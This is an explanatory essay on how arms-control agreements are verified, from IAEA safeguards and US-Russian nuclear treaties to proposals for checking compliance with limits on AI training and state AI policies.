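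The group made much more progress in 2026. Delegates had agreed on roughly 60% of the draft report, at least informally, at the start of the February session, and on 93.5% by the end of the August session, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had agreed on the whole section on annual returns, after a last-minute delay when Iran and the United States both asked for more time. Russia had wanted the group to consider its proposal to extend the returns to military laboratories that states run abroad.

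The percentage may overstate how close the group is to success. It measures how much of the text delegates have accepted, and the remaining paragraphs include some of the hardest to agree on. States can also withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. Exporting and importing countries still disagreed about whether states should be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment. This dispute is related to another American objection to the 2001 protocol, which was that it would weaken export controls.

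The parties broadly agree that the 2027 review conference should create another working group to discuss verification. They have argued over whether that group should consider only legally binding measures and which parts of the convention it should cover. In February the United States wanted to limit the group to the articles on possessing and destroying weapons, while many others wanted a broader scope. Delegates settled most of the text on scope in August.

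The current group was due to hold its final session from December 7 to 11, 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could collapse without an agreement. If the session succeeds, the convention will still have no inspectors, but its parties can start discussing in 2027 what inspectors might do.

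## Nuclear safeguards and inspectors who keep declarations confidential

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, relies on a permanent inspectorate, the IAEA. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. The public sees the agency's conclusions but almost none of the information behind them. A body that read secret AI policies and published only its findings would work in much the same way.

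### From a secret declaration to a public conclusion

A state first declares to the IAEA its nuclear material and the design of each facility, then sends regular updates. Inspectors check that the facilities match the designs, audit the operators' records, and count, weigh and measure the material.

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 300 kg should have 400 kg left. If inspectors find 399 kg, the gap may be a measurement error, but if they find 370 kg, the operator has to explain the missing 30 kg. This accounting is less reliable at very large plants. If a plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the total could be off by 80 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb.

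Inspectors cannot stay at every plant all year, so they install cameras and put seals on containers. An intact seal indicates that nobody has opened the container since the last visit. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because tiny particles can reveal how highly uranium was enriched there. The laboratories that analyze the cloths receive them under code numbers, without the name of the country.

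*The Structure and Content of Agreements*, the IAEA's model for these arrangements, bars the agency from sharing what it learns with any state, organization or person. The exceptions are details that the agency's Board of Governors needs and summaries that the Board and the states concerned agree to publish.

| Who | What they normally see |
|---|---|
| The inspected state | Its own records and declaration, and the results of inspections on its territory |
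| The inspectorate | Every state's declarations, measurements and camera recordings, though only staff who need a file may read it |
| The Board, which has 35 member states | The director general's reports, with as much detail as it needs to judge compliance |
| The public | Annual conclusions, any reports the Board releases, and leaks |

The IAEA's annual conclusions differ in strength. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. For 75 of them, it reached the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 92, it concluded this only about the material they had declared. It drew no conclusion for 15 states that had an outdated type of agreement meant for countries with little or no nuclear material. The other eight, including the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had more limited agreements.

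A reader can therefore tell whether the agency is vouching for a state's whole program or only the declared part, without seeing any of the evidence.

### What a random check can find

Inspectors often check a random sample of items instead of all of them. Suppose a state declares 100 canisters of uranium, but 5 of them contain something else. Inspectors choose 30 at random and measure the contents. The first false canister escapes if it is among the 70 they leave alone, which has a probability of 70/100. The second must then be among the other 69 unchecked canisters out of the remaining 99, and so on. The probability that all five escape is:

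70/100 × 69/99 × 68/98 × 67/97 × 66/96 ≈ 0.16

The inspectors therefore have about an 84% chance of finding at least one. The table shows how this changes with the number of false canisters.

| False canisters out of 100 | Chance of finding at least one with 30 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 95 |
| 5 | 84% | 45 |
| 10 | 98% | 25 |

Sampling is good at catching a state that has to falsify many canisters to get enough material for a bomb. A state could instead remove a little from every canister, so inspectors also need to measure some of them very precisely. The arithmetic holds only if the measurements always expose a false canister and the state cannot predict which ones inspectors will choose. If the state picked the 30 canisters itself, the inspectors would probably find no false ones.

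If a state declares 100 canisters, inspectors can open a sample of them to test whether the declaration is correct. Even opening all 100 would not reveal a 101st in a building the state had never declared, so sampling cannot show that the declaration is complete.

### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Before 1991, Iraq regularly passed its inspections. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a nuclear weapon in other buildings at the same center, and engineers were building secret enrichment plants elsewhere. The inspectors were right about the declared fuel, but anyone who took their conclusion to cover Iraq's whole nuclear program was misled. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a rushed effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the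 inspected fuel between visits, but the Gulf War interrupted it.

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, on one occasion in 1990. Samples that inspectors took from the plant and its waste contradicted the declaration, indicating at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Part of any batch of plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium, so the ratio of the two shows how long ago the batch was separated.

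This showed that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The United States supplied satellite images of two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste, and in February 1993 the agency asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, then announced in March that it would leave the treaty.

South Africa is the most encouraging of the three cases. It joined the treaty in 1991 and declared how much highly enriched uranium it had, as its safeguards agreement required, but did not mention that much of it had come from bombs. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. Inspectors had been checking the uranium for more than a year by then.

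The inspectors then reconstructed that history by comparing years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the uranium that remained, interviewing staff, and visiting former weapons sites, including test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. Officials had destroyed many of the program's documents, but the plant's records survived. The agency found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete or that any of the program continued. It could investigate this thoroughly because the government wanted it to succeed and gave it wide access.

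### What the Additional Protocol changed

According to an IAEA booklet, safeguards focused mainly on declared material until the cases of Iraq and North Korea showed that inspectors also had to look for undeclared work. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access.

A state with a protocol in force must also report on its uranium mines, its manufacture of enrichment equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. It must describe every building on its nuclear sites, so Iraq would have had to account for the other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors can take samples, and they can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. The state can cover sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

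The protocol does not let inspectors search a whole country at will, and a state can still lie about a site that nobody suspects. But a secret program has to hide more of its supply chain, and one unexplained purchase or particle can lead inspectors to ask about the rest. The IAEA draws its broader conclusion only for states with a protocol in force, and doing so can take years. In 2025 it drew this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with protocols, according to the EU (2026).

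### What inspectors could conclude about Iran

Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021. On May 31, 2025, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that Iran had not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places. The IAEA (2025) assessed that the three places had been part of a secret program that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had also cleaned up sites and barred experienced inspectors. On June 12, the agency's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

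On the same day, Iran declared a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined later that month. The agency withdrew its inspectors. Iran later let them into some undamaged facilities but not the bombed ones. New US and Israeli strikes in February 2026 stopped the visits again.

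IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board in June, and news accounts of a later one in November show how little the agency could establish:

| Question | What the IAEA could say in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Could it inspect the Bushehr power plant? | Yes, in June and September |
| How much uranium enriched to 60% did Iran have when the bombing began? | An estimated 440.9 kg, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg |
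| How much does Iran have now, and where is it? | Unknown |
| Where is the new Isfahan plant, and does it contain nuclear material? | Unknown |
| How many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, does Iran have? | Unknown, because inspectors lost access to the workshops in 2021 |
| Has Iran diverted declared material to weapons? | Neither established nor ruled out |
| Is there undeclared material or work? | No assurance that there is none |

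Even careful news reports can make these findings sound more certain than they are. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) stated in November that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 440.9 kg. That was the agency's estimate for June 13, 2025, and some of the uranium may have been destroyed, buried or moved since then. Commercial satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but could not show what the vehicles carried.

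Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, stressed in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that the agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of nuclear material. He also argued that Iran could not safely admit inspectors to sites under attack, and that the agency had stopped work first. He is right that "cannot verify" does not mean that Iran diverted anything. But the agreement also requires Iran to provide reports and access, so Iran can breach it even if all its nuclear material is still in peaceful use.

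The danger of further bombing is a good reason to keep inspectors away from a damaged tunnel, but a weaker one to withhold documents. Iran did not provide the design of the Isfahan plant even after the IAEA offered to examine it at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization in Tehran.

Iran may also be holding back because a document giving the location of its uranium could help an enemy bomb it. In a letter to the agency, Iran stressed the need for confidentiality after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program. Confidential inspection works only if the state trusts inspectors to keep its secrets, and two IAEA members had just bombed the sites in question. Iran's fear is therefore reasonable, whether or not it is the real reason for its silence.

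The Board repeated its finding on June 10, 2026, in a resolution that the IAEA published under the same title as Grossi's report. The resolution called on Iran to let Grossi provide assurances about the "correctness and completeness" of its declarations. In September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Association, 2026) described action there as unlikely because Russia and China, which can veto it, had voted against the referral. At the Board's November meeting, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

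The inspectorate reported clearly which facts it had verified and which it had not, but it had no power to make Iran open the sites.

### Confidential review of AI policies

Suppose several allied governments set up a panel to review one another's secret rules on autonomous weapons. Three reviewers visit a capital, read the main directive, its classified annex and any waivers in a secure room, and leave without copies. They answer a question the governments agreed on in advance: may a weapon attack a person without someone first approving that target? The panel then publishes "yes", "no" or "could not determine".

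This would be much better evidence than an official's assurance, because the reviewers would have read the exceptions. It could work among allies, but the IAEA's experience suggests several problems.

The reviewers would need security clearances and knowledge of both weapons and law, and most such people work for governments. The IAEA's safeguards staff is far larger and more varied, with more than 900 people from 95 countries, according to Aparo's *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification*. A host government would want to veto reviewers it considered spies, but Iran's exclusion of experienced inspectors shows how a state can abuse such a veto. The panel could offer ten names for the three places, let the host reject up to three, and publish the number rejected.

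**Preventing leaks.** On June 4, 2026, the IAEA sent member states its restricted report on Iran. Reuters quoted it the same day in *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (Dawn, 2026), six days before the Board released it. In November, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) quoted another restricted report on Iran. Both documents were reports sent to many governments, not inspectors' raw files, so the AI panel could reduce the risk of leaks by giving its detailed reasons only to the state it reviewed.

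A policy would still be harder to protect than most nuclear records, because a reviewer could remember a sensitive detail without a copy, such as that an operator has eight seconds to veto an attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* has rules on staff conduct and procedures for breaches of confidentiality. An AI panel would need similar rules, but punishing a leaker would not make the information secret again.

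Reviewers might miss a document that changes the meaning of the one they read, so the state should see the draft finding and be able to respond. If it still disagreed, it could appeal to a second group, which would read the same papers. The IAEA's model agreement lets a state take many disputes to arbitration, but not disputes over the most serious question, a finding by the Board that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted.

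Najafi called the September resolution "a political tool", and its sponsors did include the country that had bombed Iran. An AI panel would be easier to trust if its reviewers alone decided what a policy permits and governments voted only on how to respond.

Competent laboratories that measure the same uranium should get nearly the same result, but a policy's text leaves more room for disagreement. The Pentagon's directive sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", and competent lawyers could disagree about whether a commander who approves an area and a type of target has met it. The panel could reliably say whether a policy requires approval of each target, but not whether the policy is "responsible". Governments would also have to decide whether the question put to the panel was a good one. Similarly, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International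 Agreements on AI* that a state could verifiably obey technical limits on AI without the limits achieving their purpose.

The hardest problem would be checking that a state had disclosed every relevant policy. Nuclear inspectors could challenge North Korea's account and check South Africa's because making plutonium leaves waste and enriching uranium uses ore and equipment. A minister can write a one-page exemption to an AI policy without leaving similar physical evidence. Reviewers could look for signs of an exemption by interviewing officers and comparing the policy with orders, training materials and software settings, but this would require much more access than reading a directive in a secure room.

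The panel could deal with this by publishing findings of different strengths, as the IAEA does. The weaker finding would be that the documents the state provided require human approval. The stronger one would add that reviewers with wide access had searched for conflicting rules and found none. If they could not see the annex, they should publish no conclusion about the policy as a whole. Even the stronger finding would cover only the rules. Other states would need evidence from exercises or operations to learn whether soldiers followed them.

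The most powerful states might not agree to any of this. In the five recognized nuclear powers, the IAEA inspects only selected civilian facilities, from which those states can withdraw material, and does not check their weapons. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues expect in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that states will accept transparency about AI in proportion to the risks they perceive. The United States and China might therefore let a panel read a few policies of their own choosing, but other states could not treat a favorable finding on those policies as a judgment of either country's military AI as a whole.

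## US-Soviet and US-Russian nuclear reductions

The IAEA does not check the weapons of the recognized nuclear powers, so the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, had to find ways to check each other's. They cut their arsenals through a series of treaties with increasingly detailed verification, and through parallel public pledges in 1991 and 1992 with no verification. The treaties gave each government good evidence about the other's missiles, but outsiders still cannot confirm how far Russia kept its pledges.

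### Limits that satellites could check

The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines. Neither side admitted inspectors. Each monitored the other with its own satellites and other remote intelligence collection, known as "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide launchers from it.

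Analysts could count new missile silos in satellite photographs because a silo takes months to build and cannot move. They could not see how many warheads each missile carried. The negotiators limited launchers, which they could count, but the number of warheads mattered more. Both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile, and over the next decade they added thousands of warheads without needing more launchers.

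Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, compare SALT I with similar but failed talks in 1964 about a freeze. They argue that SALT I succeeded because, by then, satellites let each side check the limits without the other's help.

### The tradeoff between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman argue more broadly that rivals seldom get further than this because monitoring must meet two conditions. It must reveal cheating often enough to deter it, but it must not expose so many weaknesses that the monitoring state would gain more by breaking the deal and exploiting them. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack the base. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two states will keep arming, even though a deal would leave both better off.

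They express part of this in a formula. One state might arm in secret, and the other has only its own intelligence to catch it. A deal without inspections is possible if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit the deal creates, which a cheater would lose if caught. G is the gain from becoming armed, k is the cost of trying, and δ, a number just below 1, discounts later payoffs. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating and the right side is the expected reward. Success counts toward the penalty because, in the model, a newly armed state cannot hide that it is armed.

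Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt has a 20% chance of success and costs 1, becoming armed is worth 30, and the deal is worth 10. If δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, the expected reward is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5, and the expected penalty is 2 + 8τ. The deal can hold only if τ is at least 0.375. If satellites would reveal 60% of attempts, as they might with silos, the states do not need inspectors. If satellites would reveal only 10%, as they might with small mobile missiles, the states need inspections and have to worry about what inspectors will learn.

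A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of cheating than it appears. In two of Coe and Vaynman's cases, governments refused inspections for reasons other than hidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would find how low its military stocks had fallen, which the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein obstructed visits to his palaces and his personal security office while the CIA was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. US officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

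### Inspections under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Many of them traveled on trucks and could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about US stealth technology and radar.

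The final treaty was narrower. The two sides exchanged lists of missiles and sites, watched each other destroy the missiles, and could visit listed sites at short notice for 13 years. Each also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. American inspectors used a sensor that could distinguish the two without revealing the permitted missile's design. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

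Coe and Vaynman treat this as a success for their theory, since the deal became possible once inspections became safer. But they also show that Soviet leaders had changed their minds about the danger because they had decided their generals were mostly protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, instead attributes most failures to adversaries' opposing goals. On his view, Mikhail Gorbachev's new foreign policy would matter more than the sensor. The INF case cannot settle this, because the policy and the procedures changed at about the same time.

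### What New START revealed, and to whom

New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how each side checked the other:

- **Notifications.** Russia told the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left Votkinsk, and again when it arrived at its destination. American analysts then knew where to look in satellite images.
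- **Data exchange.** Twice a year, each side gave the other the numbers, types and locations of its missiles, launchers and bombers.
- **Unique identifiers.** Each missile and bomber carried its own code, so inspectors could check that the missile in front of them was the one on the list.
- **Inspections.** Each side could make 18 short-notice visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places that held only non-deployed ones.

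At a missile base, the hosts gave the inspectors a list of how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to examine. The hosts could cover the warheads as long as the inspectors could still count them. If the hosts had listed four warheads and the inspectors counted five objects under the covers, the list was false.

Like the IAEA's random checks of uranium canisters, checking one missile per visit was good at catching large violations but could miss small ones. If 10 of 200 missiles each carried an extra warhead, ten random inspections would have only about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them, but the extra warheads would make little military difference.

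The public learned much less than the two governments did. Under the earlier START treaty, the exchanged data was classified and the public got only totals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data Exchange*. New START worked in a similar way:

| Information | Given to the other government | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for the three limits | Yes | Yes, for both countries |
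| Numbers and types at each base | Yes | Only if a government chose to publish its own |
| Identifiers and notices of movements | Yes | No |
| Warheads on a particular missile | Yes, during inspections | No |

The State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2013) gives Russia 1,480 warheads on 492 deployed missiles and bombers, and the United States 1,654 on 792. The treaty allowed the American totals because its limits applied only from 2018. Outsiders could calculate some other figures from such totals. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* subtracted Russia's 521 deployed delivery vehicles from a total of 865 to find that 344 were not deployed, but the totals did not show whether Russia would destroy or store them.

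Even the warhead totals depended on agreed counting rules. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although some could carry 16 or more, and it did not limit warheads in storage.

These treaties verified objects and numbers, not secret doctrine or intentions. In February 2010, two months before the two presidents signed New START, Russia's president approved a policy on nuclear deterrence and kept the text secret. US plans for using nuclear weapons are secret too. An inspector could have counted every warhead at a base without learning when either president would order a launch. Inspectors have nothing comparable to count when a promise is about decisions, such as the US-Chinese pledge of human control over nuclear use.

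### Suspension, expiry and what followed

The two governments stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, complaining that its inspectors did not have equal access to the United States. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect such places. This was the fear Coe and Vaynman describe, though it may have been partly a pretext, because Russia had blocked inspections before those attacks.

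When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep to the treaty's limits. It would also still announce ballistic missile launches, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, but it ended the data exchanges and other notifications. Washington called the suspension legally invalid and withheld much of its own information in response, under the measures described in the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023).

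American assessments then became less precise. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, one below the limit. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reported that US officials thought Russia had probably stayed under the limit at the end of that year. For 2024, the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reported that they had high confidence Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, but said it "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times. The State Department (2025) told Congress that it could no longer provide Russia's totals. Without Russian cooperation, US intelligence could still rule out a large buildup, but not a small breach.

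New START expired on February 5, 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, without verification. Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, but when the treaty expired he called for a new one instead. A senior US official told a disarmament conference that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate", RFE/RL reported. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, warned senators that Russia could quickly load more warheads onto its missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

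*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a US-Russian handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But The War Zone reported that the White House press secretary, when asked about a temporary agreement to respect New START's limits, answered "Not to my knowledge". That evidence was not enough for other states to credit either government with an agreement.

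On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results. China also has little reason to accept limits while it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) notes.

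Washington's wish to include China seems to have mattered more to New START's expiry than the tradeoff between transparency and security, which does not explain it well. For years, both governments had found the treaty's inspections informative enough and safe enough, and Putin's last offer required no inspections. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that verification is a serious technical problem but first asks why adversaries choose to negotiate at all.

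### The pledges of 1991 and 1992

In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, mostly shorter-range weapons for use in battle. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar pledges eight days later. Both sides added to their pledges in January 1992, when Boris Yeltsin led an independent Russia. These pledges are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

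| | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Ground weapons | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles | Destroy the same types, and nuclear mines |
| Naval weapons | Remove tactical weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft, and destroy many of them | Remove the same types and destroy a third |
| Other tactical weapons | Keep some bombs for aircraft in Europe | Destroy half the air-launched weapons and half the air defense warheads |
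| What it later said | It had completed the withdrawals by July 1992 and dismantled the last artillery shell in 2003 | By 2000 it had carried out the naval, air and air defense pledges and nearly finished destroying the ground weapons |

The main advantage of this route was speed. The START I treaty, which the two countries signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate. The Soviet Union was breaking up, with tactical weapons spread across several of its republics, so a new treaty would probably have come too late to help. Russia had brought all of these weapons back to its own territory by May 1992.

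But the governments exchanged no list of the weapons they started with, and several of Russia's pledges were to destroy a fraction of an unknown total. Even if an intelligence agency had established that Russia had 2,500 air-launched weapons left, it could not have determined from that number whether Russia had kept its promise to destroy half. Russia would have broken the promise if it had started with 4,000 weapons, but destroyed more than it promised if it had started with 7,000.

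Tactical warheads are also hard to monitor. They are small, Russia stores them in bunkers and dismantles them in closed plants, and many of the aircraft and missiles that can carry them also carry conventional weapons. Satellites can show activity at a storage site but not how many warheads are inside. In 2004 a senior US official expressed concern that Russia had not entirely kept its pledges. The Russian Foreign Ministry rejected the criticism and said the pledges had been voluntary steps, not obligations.

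No foreign inspector confirmed the American reductions either. But Congress funded the work, journalists covered it, and allied governments knew when the weapons left their territory, so the public record, though partial, is much better for the United States than for Russia.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that does not want to arm needs no deal, and they set that case aside as uninteresting. The American cuts came close to this case, because an army that no longer expected to fight in Germany had little use for nuclear artillery. After 1992, Russia's conventional forces became much weaker, which made tactical nuclear weapons more valuable to it, and nobody could check how many it kept. Unverified pledges are most believable when a government no longer wants the weapons, and other states should reconsider the pledges when that changes.

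### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a large radar farther inland could help guide interceptors. In 1983 US satellites photographed such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

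The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar, though both accepted that it existed and where it stood. Outsiders had to infer its purpose from its location, direction and design. In 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress walk through the unfinished building. The visitors doubted that the radar could guide a missile defense, but their visit did not end the dispute.

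In October 1989, six years after the radar was first photographed, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his country's legislature that it was a clear breach. The Soviet Union then dismantled it. National technical means had worked well at finding the radar, but it took new leaders, who wanted better relations with Washington, to admit the breach.

### The 9M729 missile and secret evidence

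In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. It did not name the missile or say where and when Russia had tested it. Russia denied the charge, asked for details and made accusations of its own, including that US missile defense launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. INF inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, so neither side could demand an inspection.

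The United States identified the missile as the 9M729 in 2017 and explained the alleged breach a year later. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft over any distance from a fixed launcher. According to the US director of national intelligence, Russia had tested the 9M729 beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test might have looked legal by itself, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

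In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military officers what it said were the missile's launcher and container, and gave its maximum range as 480 km. The United States and most of its allies did not attend. The display proved little because observers cannot determine a missile's range by looking at its container.

Tracking data from the tests would have been much better evidence, but publishing it could have shown Russia what American sensors could detect and how to hide the next test. Coe and Vaynman call this a "disclosure dilemma", in which publishing evidence of one breach can make later ones harder to find. Other governments also had reason to be wary of American assurances. US intelligence had concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, and Coe and Vaynman note that this finding rested almost entirely on presumption.

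Critics have criticized the United States' handling of suspected violations for opposite reasons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States is usually "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The missile dispute partly supports this, since US officials later dated the first flight tests to the late 2000s, but they may have needed years to connect the different kinds of test. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticizes a later American report on other countries' compliance for offering little evidence.

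NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding in December 2018, more than four years after the first public accusation, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. The joint statement by 29 governments is much weaker evidence if most of them were relying on the same American briefings. The Dutch government's statement was stronger evidence, because it told its parliament that it had confirmed the finding from its own sources. An undecided government outside the alliance could learn more by asking each ally what it had checked for itself than by counting endorsements.

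## Proposals for checking AI development without revealing its secrets

Several research groups are trying to design checks on AI that would avoid the disclosure dilemma of the 9M729 missile dispute. In most of their proposals, sensitive data would go into a device or room that both sides trust, and only a short answer would come out, such as whether a data center is following an agreed rule.

These proposals check conduct, so an inspector who counts AI chips, or confirms that a company tested a model before releasing it, does not need to read the government's policy on either. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules on how companies develop and deploy the most advanced AI can be verified and independently audited. A state could therefore keep its policy secret and still prove that its largest data centers obey a particular limit. This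 method would not work for conduct that leaves no trace in a data center, such as how long the state gives a soldier to veto an attack.

### Turning a goal into a checkable claim

Suppose two governments replace a vague promise to develop AI safely with a rule that nobody may carry out a training run above a certain size without a safety test. In training, thousands of chips work through data and gradually adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The governments would have to settle several details before anyone could check the rule:

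- They need a unit of size. The usual one is the number of arithmetic operations, because inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and the time they run.
- They need to define a run. A company might pause training and resume it later, or start from an older model, so the rule has to say which operations count together.
- They need to name the test, the result that counts as passing, and who runs it.
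- They need a deadline, which could be before the run passes the limit or before the company releases the model.
- They need to say whose chips the rule covers, and in particular whether it covers the military's.

Baker and colleagues turn other goals into claims in a similar way. For example, a developer's promise to share its best model with other countries becomes a claim that a named model produces the answers foreign users receive, and that this model outperforms the developer's other models.

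Under their scheme, the owners and users of large groups of chips, called clusters, would declare what they have and what they do with it. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, stresses that such self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Inspectors would test whether a declaration is correct by asking whether the declared work happened as described and followed the rule. They would test whether it is complete by asking whether the declared chips did any other large job and whether the state has large undeclared clusters.

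A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect a false description of a training run 95% of the time but a hidden cluster only 20% of the time, the system has roughly a 20% chance of catching a careful cheat.

Narrower claims need fewer checks. Verifying that a company ran a certain test on a certain model, for example, doesn't require searching the country for hidden chips. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, gives three examples of claims that the firm's tools might support: that certain chips are only running finished models, not training new ones; that the model in use is one that passed certain tests; and that training is following agreed code and data. Each claim covers only known chips, so it could be true even if a hidden cluster were breaking the rules.

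### Why the chip count must be nearly complete

Simple arithmetic can sometimes rule out a breach without anyone seeing a company's code. Suppose a state declares 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of their maximum speed. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they would perform:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations

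If the rule requires a safety test for any run above 7 × 10^25 operations, these chips could not have completed a run that large in that time. But 5,000 hidden chips would add about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, enough to exceed the limit if the state used all the chips together. Inspectors could therefore account for every declared chip and still wrongly conclude that the state could not have exceeded the limit.

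| Chips and speed | Operations in 90 days | Could they exceed 7 × 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 declared chips at 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | No |
| 20,000 declared and 5,000 hidden chips at 40% | 7.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 20,000 declared chips at 50% | 7.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
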